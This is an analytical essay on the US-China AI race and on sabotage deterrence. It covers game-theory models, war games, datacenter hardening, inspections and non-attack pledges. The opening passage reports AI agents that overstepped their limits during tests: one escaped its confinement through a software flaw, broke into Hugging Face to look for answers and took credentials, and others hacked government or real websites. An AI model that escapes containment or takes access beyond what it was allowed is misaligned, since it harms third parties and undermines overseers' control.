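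The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced the breach on 23 September. He said that OpenAI had not notified his government until 10 September, twelve weeks after the event, and that investigators would look into why the government's systems had missed it. Three other government websites might have been affected. OpenAI said its models had been trying to look up answers and that it had found no evidence they had reached patient records. Reuters' *Australia says OpenAI agent hacked into government website* (2026) reported that the models had obtained aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and described the episode as possibly the first known hack of a government website by an AI agent.

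A more sophisticated intrusion had become public in July. According to an alert from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), Australia's cyber-intelligence agency, OpenAI was testing a combination of its GPT-5.6 Sol model and an internal prototype. The task was to find known software vulnerabilities in a controlled setting. The system instead found a flaw in the software meant to confine it, got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where researchers share models and data, to look for the answers. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the system gained access to some internal datasets and credentials.

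Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion before anyone had publicly identified its source. OpenAI claimed responsibility on 21 July and called the behaviour unintended. In its later technical report, the company conceded that some early signals could have prompted a faster response, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

In another case, OpenAI says that Irregular, a firm that tests its models, set up a hacking exercise against a fictional target and told the models that they had no internet access. A configuration error had given them access, so they did not need to escape to get online. The fictional target happened to share its name with a real website, and a model attacked the real one, thinking it was part of the exercise.

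None of these systems was trying to sabotage a rival's AI project, and the known damage was small. OpenAI could also trace what had happened from its own side, which made the incident much easier to investigate than an ordinary foreign hack. But Australia, which is on good terms with the United States, received the evidence through a company that took twelve weeks to come forward. If the portal had belonged to the Chinese government and Chinese investigators had found the intruder first, they would have seen an American AI system copying files from a state network. The White House could truthfully have said that it knew nothing about the intrusion, but Beijing would probably have had little reason to believe that, and American officials might have needed weeks to find out whether it was true.

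News of the Australian breach came on the second day of Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, as Cory Alpert notes in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026). He argues that the incident raised for the first time the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts without any political decision. Older malware such as Stuxnet also spread further than its makers intended, but someone had decided to release it against an enemy.

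Governments cannot yet count on companies to clear up such confusion quickly. OpenAI publicly discussed another episode, which it called the "wiki incident", only after Reuters had reported it. OpenAI then said that the industry did not yet have a clear standard for reporting such unintended behaviour, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. A government running a secret project would be even slower to explain an incident, because the explanation would reveal what its models could do.

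These accidents also give saboteurs a new excuse. A state that damaged a rival's training run could plausibly blame an experiment that had escaped from one of its own laboratories, because such escapes have happened. The rival would then have to decide whether to accept an explanation that might be true, knowing that the next saboteur could offer the same one.

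## What do game models and war games predict?

No government is known to have had to decide whether to attack another nuclear power's AI project, so researchers have studied hypothetical versions of that decision. Some model it as a game with a few moves and work out which move is best for each player. Others run war games and observe how people playing ministers or company executives respond to a crisis.

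Most of the mathematical models are solved by finding a Nash equilibrium, a combination of moves in which no player can do better by changing only its own move. An equilibrium can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, the best-known example, each player does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but when both betray, both end up worse off than if neither had.

### Why both sides might sabotage

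*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper (Root 2026), models the race between the United States and China as a series of games. In the simplest one, each country chooses its policy once. The two economies grow fastest if both countries cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other. The payoffs below are invented but have the same structure, with the American payoff first.

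| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| **United States cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **United States sabotages** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets a payoff of 5 by sabotaging and 3 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 1 by sabotaging and 0 by cooperating. China faces the same payoffs, so both countries sabotage and get 1 each.

This prediction is gloomier than that of Hendrycks and colleagues, who hope the threat of sabotage will prevent a bid for dominance. Such a threat cannot work in a game that both sides play once, at the same moment, because neither government can wait to see what the other does. Root's first result therefore depends on sabotage being the better choice even against a rival that is behaving well. If it is the better choice only against a rival that is racing, mutual sabotage is no longer inevitable.

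Root then adds "wonder weapons" that might follow from an AGI breakthrough, repeated play, and preemptive strikes, and each addition makes the competition worse. The effect of repeated play is surprising, since it often helps people cooperate. Suppose both countries in the table cooperate until one cheats, and the other then sabotages forever. Cheating gains 2 in the first round and loses 2 in every later round, so it brings no net gain if there is always at least a 50 percent chance of another round. Root's result may differ because a wonder weapon could end the contest, which would give a cheat little reason to fear later punishment. If breakthroughs came slowly and gave only small advantages, repetition might well help.

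In the last version, Root includes accumulating risks to both countries, such as misuse of AI, systems that pursue the wrong goals, and the spread of dangerous capabilities. These could make cooperation on nonproliferation worthwhile, depending on how large the governments think the shared danger is. Another RAND model gives a formula for how large it has to be.

### When racing stops being the best choice

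In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) model two countries that each choose to develop AGI at either a baseline pace or an accelerated pace with less attention to risk. Exactly one country will build AGI and receive *A*, while the other receives a smaller benefit, *B*, from adopting the technology later. If both move at the same pace, they have equal chances of being first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance falls to *x*, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm, *c*, which covers loss of control, new weapons of mass destruction and conflict between great powers.

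A country that accelerates while its rival holds back raises its own chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − *x*. Accelerating is the better choice whatever the rival does as long as

(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

The left side is the expected gain from a better chance of being first. It equals 16 when *A* is 100, *B* is 20 and *x* is 0.3, which are illustrative values chosen here. The table shows one country's payoff when the shared cost is below 16 and when it is above.

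| This country | Rival | *c* = 10 | *c* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 60 | 60 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 66 | 56 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 34 | 24 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 50 | 40 |

When *c* is 10, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both accelerate and get 50 each, although both would get 60 at the baseline pace. When *c* is 20, a country that accelerates while its rival stays at the baseline pace reduces its own payoff from 60 to 56, so both staying at that pace is an equilibrium. But if its rival accelerates, a country does better to accelerate too, so a mutual race is also an equilibrium. Abraham and colleagues call this a coordination game, because the countries have to settle on the better of two stable outcomes.

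To choose the baseline pace, each government has to trust the other enough to do the same. If *q* is the chance that the rival holds back, then under these payoffs holding back is better when *qc* exceeds (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). With the numbers above, a government facing a shared cost of 20 needs to be at least 80 percent confident that its rival will hold back. If the cost is 50, it needs to be only 32 percent confident. A greater danger makes restraint easier, but only if each government thinks the other might also hold back.

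In the RAND model, mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state if the shared danger is large enough and each side expects the other to go along. That condition qualifies some more optimistic conclusions. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is rational for each state. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also compares the possible outcomes and finds that the best one overall is for neither side to race, but it goes further and treats holding back as viable for one state alone.

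Abraham and colleagues assume that two reckless projects are no more dangerous than one, so in their model a country never does better by holding back while its rival accelerates. If *c* were 20 with one country accelerating and 40 with both, a country with an accelerating rival would get 24 by holding back and 20 by accelerating too. Holding back would then be the better choice whatever the rival did. A second reckless project would plausibly add some danger, so the conclusion that one country's racing justifies another's is weaker than it looks.

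Abraham and colleagues also study a race with many rounds, in which AGI may arrive at the end of any round and countries earn something from ordinary AI in the meantime. A country that breaks a slowdown can expect its rival to accelerate for the rest of the race. With *c* still at 10, a single-round game ends in a race. But if each country earns 5 a round at the baseline pace, 3 if both accelerate, and 7 if it accelerates alone, the slowdown in the longer game holds until the chance of AGI arriving in the next round passes about 60 percent. Above that, the punishment will probably come too late to matter. In this model, at least, an agreement is most fragile when governments believe that AGI is very close.

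The countries in this model can speed up or hold back but cannot attack each other. War appears only as one of the dangers included in *c*. The model can explain why two governments might race against their own interests, but it can't predict whether either would use force to stop the other.

### Preemption without an attack

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a much bleaker conclusion about shared danger. Readers of military strategy may misread the title, because Tan works in finance, where a company preempts a competitor by investing first. In the model, a state preempts its rival by paying to deploy its own AGI first, and neither state can attack the other.

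Either state can pay a cost, *I*, to deploy AGI worth *V*. With probability π the system is safe and the state that deployed it takes the prize. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state *D*. In the winner-takes-all case, the expected payoffs are:

- for the state that deploys, π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- for the state that waits, −(1 − π)*D*

The expected loss from disaster is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares them. Deploying first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*, however bad the disaster would be.

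Suppose *V* is 25, *I* is 10, *D* is 100 and π is 0.8. A state that deploys expects to lose 10, and one that lets its rival deploy expects to lose 20. It therefore deploys, even though it expects to be worse off than if nobody had built AGI. If *D* is 1,000, the expected losses are 190 and 200, and the state still deploys. Tan calls the range of values of *V* in which this happens the "suicide region". With these values of *I* and π, it runs from 12.5 to 37.5 when *D* is 100, and from 12.5 to 262.5 when *D* is 1,000.

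In a nuclear standoff, a worse disaster gives a state a stronger reason to wait because waiting can avoid it, but the states in Tan's model can't avoid disaster by waiting.

A state that considers itself more careful than its rival has an extra incentive to hurry, which Tan calls a "saviour premium". If it thinks the rival's AGI has only a 0.6 chance of being safe, letting the rival deploy has an expected loss of 40 instead of 20. Here, a larger potential disaster gives the state more reason to deploy sooner.

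Tan's equations are compatible with those of Abraham and colleagues, although their conclusions about whether a large shared danger can stop a race seem to conflict. The danger also cancels out in the RAND model once the rival has accelerated. Tan assumes that a race is already under way and that the rival will deploy if the state does not, which amounts to setting *q* at zero. If both states could wait, each would get zero in the example instead of losing 10, and further safety research would raise π. The suicide region therefore depends on each government no longer expecting the other to wait.

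That assumption also underlies Tan's claim that a serious accident, short of a global catastrophe, would not slow the race. The claim holds if governments learned only that AI was more dangerous than they had thought. But an accident that visibly frightened both governments might also make each more confident that the other would stop.

If sabotage is added to Tan's model, a state that expects its rival to deploy AGI can try to stop it. An attack that costs *C* and works with probability *s* is worthwhile when *s*(1 − π)*D* is greater than *C*. With *s* at 0.7 and *C* at 20, an attack prevents an expected loss of only 14 when *D* is 100, so it is not worthwhile, but it prevents an expected loss of 140 when *D* is 1,000. A danger that doesn't discourage a state from deploying AGI, because it is so widely shared, could therefore still lead its rival to attack. Tan doesn't draw this conclusion,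 but it supports the claim by Hendrycks and his co-authors that states will want to sabotage reckless projects. It also suggests that public warnings about catastrophe could make a preventive attack more likely.

Tan proposes to make whoever deploys an unsafe system liable for the harm and to share the prize. With *D* at 100, giving the state that waits 40 percent of *V* would be just enough to eliminate the suicide region. But a promise to share would face the commitment problem.

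### Does MAIM have a Nash equilibrium?

Some critics argue that MAIM cannot be stable because it has no Nash equilibrium. In their view, the prize for building superintelligence may be unlimited while sabotage only delays a project, so aggressive development always beats restraint.

The objection is wrong if taken literally. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and moves, and finite payoffs, has at least one equilibrium, provided that players may choose between moves at random. If racing is always better than restraint, then a race is the equilibrium. Nash's theorem does not cover games with an infinite prize, but assuming an infinite prize leads to an implausible conclusion. Any chance of an infinite gain would outweigh any finite loss, so even a 99 percent chance of nuclear retaliation would not deter anyone.

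The more useful version of the objection, that mutual restraint is not an equilibrium, holds for some payoffs and sabotage success rates but not others. Suppose that a state gains nothing by holding back, gains 100 if it races and succeeds, and loses 50 if sabotage stops it. If sabotage works 70 percent of the time, racing has an expected payoff of −5, so the state holds back. The threat of sabotage is also believable, because a rival that would lose 100 if the project succeeded loses only 20 by attacking and avoids an expected loss of 70. If both states face these payoffs, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and neither has to attack.

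This equilibrium is easy to upset. If sabotage works only 60 percent of the time, racing has an expected payoff of 10, so the state races, its rival still gains by attacking, and the result looks like Root's mutual sabotage. The same happens if sabotage works 70 percent of the time but the rival detects only 80 percent of races, because the chance of stopping the project is then 56 percent. A larger prize also makes racing harder to deter. If success were worth 200, the chance of stopping the project would have to exceed 80 percent.

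*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that a standoff based on sabotage is stable only if each side has enough visibility and enough ability to sabotage. *Against racing to AGI* warns that AI-driven progress in surveillance may make covert sabotage increasingly infeasible. MAIM could therefore have a stable equilibrium this year and lose it later, even if neither government changes its aims. The example also leaves out the risk of mistaken attacks on a state that is holding back, and this risk would make restraint less attractive.

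### Crises played by people

Players in an exercise can argue about what is at stake, instead of accepting payoffs chosen by a model's designer. In RAND's series of "Day After AGI" exercises, players take the roles of senior members of the US National Security Council, which advises the president on security. Rich Girven of RAND reports 52 two-hour runs, each using one of nine scenarios, for a total of more than 1,400 player hours, or about 13 players a run.

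RAND ran the Two Moonshots scenario six times. In the first turn, players learned from American intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. In the second, a leading American AI company asked for government support after crossing a performance threshold that it claimed amounted to AGI. A simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and the players agreed on a recommendation for the president.

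In these exercises, players who believed in a first-mover advantage made more aggressive recommendations, as Burdette and Demelash's framework would predict. According to Predd and colleagues, that belief also affected how seriously players considered options that might help American AI development but undermine crisis stability. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American progress or counter China's. Those who emphasised safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. Players also disagreed about how much time they had, partly because they defined AGI differently.

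The exercise is useful evidence that advisers with the same information can reach opposite recommendations because they disagree about what AGI would do. It is weaker evidence about attacks, because an "aggressive" response could mean many things, and players often called for investment and looser energy regulation. It also can't show whether belief in a first-mover advantage led players to favour confronting China, since people who already favour confrontation may be readier to believe in that advantage.

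The scenario also made the decision easier by giving players a report of China's intentions, including a date, so they had less need to infer a bid for dominance from chip purchases and building sites. But the 12-month deadline made the decision harder because players knew they had little time. Everyone played an American official, so no Chinese team could misread an American move and respond to it. The exercise could therefore show what makes one government want to act, but not whether two governments would frighten each other into war.

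Intelligence Rising does have opposing teams. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) says there are typically four, representing technology companies and governments such as China and the United States. The game's developers report that a race usually emerges between the companies, which stress safety to governments but often neglect it internally. Governments that see themselves falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from "deploying radically transformative AI". The developers say this concern has grown over time. They also found that disrupting semiconductor supplies slowed progress without stopping it, and made the situation less stable.

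These preventive attacks show that intelligent people in that position can persuade themselves to use force even when no script requires it. Real governments may not do so as often, because the game exists partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from advanced AI and puts players in conditions resembling a race towards it. A player who doubted that any AI could be so transformative would have much less reason to attack. A game in which AI spread slowly and laggards caught up might produce hardly any strikes.

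In the MIRI essay, David Abecassis reports a calmer pattern from two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, in which the American and Chinese sides commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects in secret. Both projects slowed down but continued, in what he calls a stable dynamic. He had not seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even physical strikes halted AI development, though he acknowledges that his sample is limited.

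His observation does not fully support either side of the debate about MAIM. Fear of sabotage did not make the players hold back, which is what MAIM's defenders hope it will do, and covert sabotage did not regularly set off the rapid escalation that critics fear. The outcome is closest to Root's first model, in which both countries sabotage and both would be better off if neither did.

In a tabletop exercise, the rules or the facilitator usually decide what an attack achieves. If a facilitator believes that a damaged project can restart from a saved copy, sabotage will cause delays in every game that person runs. These exercises are therefore better evidence of players' willingness to use sabotage than of its effects. Even that willingness may depend on the rules, because players who expect a hack to go unpunished have little reason to refrain.

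### How far the exercises can be trusted

The people in these exercises are often well qualified. A related RAND exercise about an AI-generated virus, described in *Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026), had 119 participants over ten runs, including senior officials, analysts and subject-matter experts. But an official playing a cabinet member doesn't risk losing a city, a career or a place in history, and may be bolder than a real cabinet member would be. The official also hasn't had the months of briefings that could make a real cabinet member more frightened or more sceptical.

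Players also know roughly when the game will end. Abraham and colleagues note that when a prisoner's dilemma lasts a fixed, known number of rounds, rational players betray each other in every round, because nobody can punish a betrayal in the last round, which removes the reason to cooperate in the round before it, and so on back to the first. People are less consistent than that, but a team that attacks ten minutes before the end faces the consequences only briefly, unlike a real government.

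Rare outcomes are especially hard to study with so few runs. An event that happens in 39 percent of games would be missing from all six runs of a scenario about one time in twenty. For escalation to nuclear war, far smaller probabilities matter. If a hack had a 1.5 percent chance of starting a nuclear war, and all 52 of RAND's runs had included a hack, there would be a 46 percent chance that none of them led to war. Exercises can't measure a risk that small, though they can reveal a route to disaster that nobody had considered.

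Repeating a war game would help only up to a point. According to War on the Rocks, averaging the results of repeated games removes some but never all of the players' idiosyncrasies, and repetition is expensive. Language models could play the same crisis thousands of times at much lower cost, but their choices are sensitive to how the designer words the prompt, and their explanations may not reflect their actual reasoning. Repeated runs of the same model could also all share the same bias.

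## Can the pressure to strike first be reduced?

Hendrycks and Khoja's main reply to warnings about early attack is that the danger comes from the race to superintelligence, and that MAIM only gives it some order, with known red lines, limited first steps and a reason to accept inspectors. Their opponents would rather make an attack futile or unnecessary, so that no government has to threaten one.

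### The race or the doctrine?

Testing the reply requires comparing two versions of the same race that differ only in whether governments have announced which projects they will sabotage. The governments, the systems they build and their poor understanding of each other's projects must be the same in both. Hendrycks and Khoja show that the race is dangerous without an announcement, and Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr show that it is also dangerous with one, but neither finding establishes which is worse.

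In a hypothetical example, 100 such races take place without announced threats and 100 with them. The threats reduce the number of races in which a state bids for dominance from 40 to 20. They also make rivals more likely to attack, so that rivals strike 80 percent of real bids instead of 50 percent, and 10 percent of harmless projects instead of 5 percent.

| Outcome in 100 races | No announced threat | Announced threat |
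|---|---|---|
| Bids that rivals attack | 20 | 16 |
| Bids that nobody attacks | 20 | 4 |
| Attacks on states that were holding back | 3 | 8 |
| All attacks | 23 | 24 |

The total number of attacks hardly changes, even though the threat deters half of the bids. A supporter of MAIM would point to the second row and a critic to the third. If mistaken attacks stayed at 5 percent, the total would be 20 and the doctrine would look much better. Much therefore depends on whether announcing a threat makes a government more likely to act on a bad guess.

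Announcing a red line might increase the pressure to strike, because ignoring it would damage the leader who drew it. In August 2012 President Obama said that the use of chemical weapons in Syria would cross a red line. A year later a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people, and he came close to bombing Syria, though he had tried to stay out of its war. He then accepted a Russian proposal under which Syria gave up its declared stockpile to inspectors. The case can be used to argue for or against red lines, since this one helped bring the United States to the edge of war but also produced inspections. However, the evidence that somebody had used sarin was strong, and a leader under the same pressure over an AI project would have much weaker evidence.

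An announcement also changes what the other side expects, which is the point of Mazarr's hair-trigger objection. In the model of two governments that fear each other, it raises *r*, the perceived chance of being attacked. With the original payoffs, striking first becomes the better choice once *r* passes 50 percent. A government would cross that threshold if its rival published a doctrine of attacking and *r* rose from 40 to 55 percent as a result.

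On the other hand, a state that knows where the line is can stay away from it. Without an announcement, a Chinese laboratory would have to guess which experiment might bring American sabotage, and it could guess wrong. The benefit of an announcement depends on how clear the line is, and the intelligence recursion is so far a rather vague line.

Hendrycks and Khoja are right that the pressure to strike first would exist without MAIM, but they have not shown that MAIM relieves it. War games could provide some evidence if organisers ran the same scenario with and without announced threats and compared how often and how early the teams attacked. The published exercises on AGI crises do not appear to have made this comparison.

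### What the ABM Treaty left exposed

The two camps disagree most sharply about the datacenters themselves. MAIM's proponents want governments to leave them vulnerable, citing the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 as a precedent. The treaty allowed each superpower to defend only two areas, with at most 100 interceptors in each, and a 1974 protocol cut the number of areas to one. A country that could shoot down most of its enemy's missiles might have been tempted to strike first and rely on its defences to stop the few that survived. Both governments gave up that protection by leaving their cities open to retaliation.

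The treaty left cities exposed, though, while both countries kept hiding the submarines that would retaliate. MAIM would expose AI projects. This preserves the balance if an AI project resembles a missile defence, in that it might free its owner from the fear of retaliation. But if the owner's security depends on the project, as it would on a bomber force, exposing it recreates the vulnerability of the crowded airfields of the early 1950s. A large datacenter in 2026 partly resembles both, and it also serves millions of ordinary customers.

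Cheating on the ABM Treaty was also easy to see. A nationwide defence needed enormous radars that took years to build, and each side had promised not to interfere with the other's satellites. American satellites spotted a forbidden radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in 1983, and the Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. Satellites could likewise spot a developer digging a bunker for its chips, but they could not detect stricter staff screening or software patches, which might do more than the bunker to defeat covert sabotage.

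A developer also cannot easily stay open to one intruder and closed to the rest. If Chinese intelligence can enter a datacenter, North Korean hackers probably can too, and the nonproliferation part of *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends that governments keep dangerous AI away from such people. Hendrycks and Khoja soften the demand to stay vulnerable somewhat by asking states to avoid hardening "in ways that could be seen as a drastic escalation", which presumably permits ordinary security. But nobody has said how good security can be before it counts as drastic, and two rivals may disagree about that.

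Miles Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, goes further and suggests that the United States and China might each benefit if the other's AI systems were secure, even against its own spies. He compares this with nuclear weapons. Each country might in a few cases want to break into the other's command system, but on the whole each would rather the other kept its weapons under firm control. AI security may also be so hard that the two countries have to choose between developing it openly together and both remaining insecure. His comparison works well for the danger that a third party steals or tampers with a model, but less well for a government that fears what its rival will do with the model, because good security then protects what that government fears.

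### Making an attack futile

Mazarr calls his alternative Resilient Equilibrium. Its main element is resilience, which covers dispersing, defending and duplicating AI infrastructure and preparing society as a whole, for instance by protecting power grids and practising recovery from disasters. The other three elements are formal promises of restraint, better intelligence about foreign AI, and enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind. He wants society to be resilient because he expects the main dangers to be a long series of separate incidents, such as a terrorist's pathogen or a model that escapes control, and sabotaging a rival's datacenters would not help with most of those.

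Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy has a similar core. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it before responding. They would make the American AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled weapons as they appear. Their aim is to avoid a strategic disaster whatever course the race takes, and to keep options open for those who will have to make decisions in a world with advanced AI. They do not present the strategy as a way to win or slow the race.

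The closing-window model shows why hardening is attractive and why starting it is dangerous. In the table below, an attack brings the attacker a loss of 20, and a rival's success would bring a loss of 100. The chance that an attack works falls from 70 percent to 15 percent as the rival hardens its project.

| State of the rival's project | Chance an attack works now | Chance it works later | How sure a government must be to attack now |
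|---|---|---|---|
| Permanently exposed | 70% | 70% | It should find out first |
| Hardening just begun | 70% | 15% | 29% |
| Hardening half done | 40% | 15% | 50% |
| Hardening finished | 15% | 15% | No attack is worthwhile |

There is little pressure to strike first in either of the proposed end states. A government can wait if a rival's project will always be exposed to attack, and it has nothing to gain by attacking one that is fully hardened. The pressure is higher while a project is being hardened, and it is highest at the start, when an attack would still work well but the attacker has just learned that it soon won't. Announcing a hardening programme may therefore be more dangerous than any later stage of the work.

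This is an argument for hardening early, while rivals still think superintelligence is far away. A government that puts the chance of a real threat at 5 percent will not attack a construction site, even if it will soon lose the ability to do so. The same government might attack in a few years, when its estimate has risen to 40 percent. But hardening slows a developer down, so a government in a close race will tend to delay it until it is frightened, by which time its rivals may be frightened enough to attack.

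Hardening also changes which attacks remain possible. *Against racing to AGI* warns that if covert and cyber sabotage stop working, only missile strikes will be left. This is quite likely, because developers have commercial reasons to improve their cybersecurity now, whereas moving a datacenter underground takes years. In the meantime, a rival might be unable to break into a datacenter's network but still able to strike the building.

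Whether good cybersecurity makes war more likely depends on how much a government would lose if its rival succeeded. With the window to act about to close completely and a missile strike carrying a loss of 60, the government needs to be 86 percent sure of the threat before striking if it would lose 100 from the rival's success, but only 29 percent sure if it would lose 300. In the second case, good cybersecurity would have removed the government's milder options while leaving it willing to launch missiles.

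Once both sides have finished hardening, neither is tempted to sabotage the other, but the race goes on and neither can stop the other from winning it. Resilience alone does not reduce *L*, the loss from a rival's success. Both strategies address that loss with separate measures. Frelinger and Mueller want counters to the rival's new weapons, and Mazarr wants to keep pace in AI. If these measures brought *L* below about 29, no attack costing 20 would have been worthwhile even before the hardening began. They are plausible remedies if AI develops unevenly and gradually, as Mazarr expects. But in a recursion that produced a decade of research in a year, a country six months behind would find it very hard to keep pace or to build the counters in time.

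If only one side finishes hardening its AI projects, the result may be less stable than if neither had started. China could not slow an American project if the American AI industry could survive any attack, but the United States could still wreck a Chinese one. Chinese planners would anticipate this. Two governments that hardened their projects at about the same pace would frighten each other less, but this would take some coordination or luck.

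Forms of hardening also differ in how much they hide from a rival, which Mazarr does not discuss. Spare capacity and strong walls make an attack less likely to succeed without hiding what a project is doing. Concealment also makes an attack less likely to succeed, but it leaves the rival to imagine the worst about what it cannot find. Mazarr's list of measures includes concealing parts of the AI system, and his strategy also calls for the best possible knowledge of Chinese progress. If both countries took his advice, each would hide what the other most needed to see.

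### Protect, threaten, reassure

In his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller sorts the ways to prevent an attack on an AI project into three strategies. A state can protect the project, threaten potential attackers, or reassure them that they don't need to attack. Hardening is a form of protection. In the model, threats raise *C*, the cost of attacking, and reassurance lowers *L* or *p*, the attacker's estimate of the probability that the threat is real.

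Threats and reassurance work much better together than apart. In the earlier example, a government facing a sharply closing window should attack if it is more than 33 percent sure that the danger is real. A threat of retaliation that doubles the cost of attacking, from 20 to 40, raises this threshold to 57 percent. Reassurance that halves the feared loss, from 100 to 50, has the same effect. If a state achieves both, even a government that is certain of the danger should not attack, because the cost of 40 exceeds the expected saving of 35.

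Threats and reassurances tend to undercut each other. A state that loudly threatens to punish attackers may look like one that would misuse superintelligence. Thomas Schelling pointed out that a threat to shoot a man if he takes another step also has to contain a promise not to shoot him if he stops. An AI power would likewise have to convince its rival both that attacking would bring disaster and that holding back would not.

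Another weakness of threats is that they deter covert sabotage less than overt attacks, because a saboteur who expects to stay anonymous has less reason to fear retaliation. The United States has hinted that it might respond to a severe cyberattack with nuclear weapons. *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks* (Al-Sayed, 2026) also finds this hint in the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review. The hint probably discourages strikes on American datacenters, but it also makes any confusion about who attacked, or whether anyone did, more dangerous.

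Reassurance is easier to attempt, but the commitment problem makes it hard to do credibly. Mazarr proposes that a country show restraint in how it uses each new AI capability, so that others do not expect to be subjugated. Such restraint is more convincing than a statement because the country gives something up. In the MIRI essay on MAIM, Abecassis raises the possibility of offering inducements alongside threats, such as a share in the benefits of AI. A rival that already received a share would lose less by coming second, provided it expected to keep receiving that share once it could no longer enforce the arrangement.

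### Promises not to attack

India and Pakistan have a treaty somewhat like the formal promise that Mazarr proposes. In 1988 they agreed not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and every January since 1992 they have exchanged lists of the sites it covers, despite several armed confrontations. Two hostile nuclear powers can evidently keep such a promise for decades. But both already had nuclear weapons, or were close to having them, when they began exchanging lists, so neither could expect a lasting nuclear monopoly over the other.

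The pledge would mainly reduce preemptive fear. A government that believes the promise lowers its estimate of *r*, and so has less reason to strike first in self-defence. The pledge would reduce preventive fear much less, because a state would give up its means of stopping a rival without the rival becoming any less frightening. It would also favour the leader, whose more advanced project would be protected, while the country behind would lose its means of slowing the leader down. China would probably want something in return, such as a limit on how far ahead the United States could get.

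A pledge not to attack would not stop covert sabotage by a government that expected to get away with it. If a training run failed during a crisis, the country running it would have to decide whether to suspect a broken promise as well as an attack. Mazarr accepts that promises alone would not remove the mistrust, and sees them as a base for further measures. They could be most useful against missile strikes, because an attacker could not deny launching the missiles and would face worse consequences if it had publicly promised not to.

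### Inspections and earlier limits

Inspections change *p* directly, and they help a state that really is not seeking dominance more than any other remedy does. In the earlier example, an agency's warning signs left a 32 percent chance that a project was a bid for dominance. Suppose inspectors would find evidence of a real bid 90 percent of the time and wrongly report one in a harmless project 10 percent of the time. If they find nothing, the chance falls to 5 percent, which is too low to justify even the deniable hacking of the earlier examples.

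Brundage, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, proposes basing inspections on chips, because a few companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands make most of the advanced ones or the machines that produce them. Knowing where the chips are would not be enough, since one country may control a datacenter inside another, and the same hardware can be used for many kinds of work. He hopes that special-purpose hardware could let outsiders confirm that certain properties of an AI system had not changed, without revealing the system itself. He also suggests smaller steps that could start sooner, such as mutual visits to research facilities and advance notice of major new models.

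Inspection is particularly risky under MAIM because an inspector who learns where the chips are also learns where to attack. Iran's experience in 2025 has probably reminded other governments of this. A country whose projects can survive an attack has less to fear from showing them, so resilience and inspection are fairly compatible as long as the resilience does not depend on concealment. Inspection is less compatible with a doctrine that keeps the inspected sites vulnerable, although Hendrycks and Khoja could answer that no government would admit inspectors without the threat of sabotage. They may be right that governments need a strong motive, but fear of an accident that would affect them all could also provide one.

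Meanwhile, American policy is making chips harder to track in one respect. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that in mid-November 2026 the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas datacenters. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that China had ordered few of the H200 chips it may still buy because it was trying to build its own supply. The restrictions may well keep China behind, which would reduce American fears. But Brundage warns that two separate supply chains would be harder to monitor than one and would give both countries less reason to negotiate.

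The earlier red lines that Abecassis prefers, on chip fabrication and concentrated computing power, would also give governments more time. A factory for advanced chips is large and takes years to build. A government that found a forbidden one could ask questions, demand an inspection and wait for an answer, because an attack would work almost as well a year later. In the model, an early line keeps *s*₁ close to *s*₀, which removes the reason to hurry.

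The MIRI essay acknowledges that the line would forestall advanced AI altogether and delay its benefits. It traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of MIRI, who proposed an international moratorium in 2023 and wrote that its members should be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike. If a joint threat of this kind requires several governments to agree that somebody has broken the rules, a single frightened leader is less likely than under MAIM to start a war over a misreading.

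By late 2026, however, the leading companies in both countries have large concentrations of chips. They have already passed the point where an early red line would be drawn, so the two governments would need to dismantle or freeze something valuable rather than just refrain from building it. Either government could suspect the other of keeping a hidden reserve. Early red lines would make a crisis much less likely once in place, but they are probably the hardest of these remedies to achieve.

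### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

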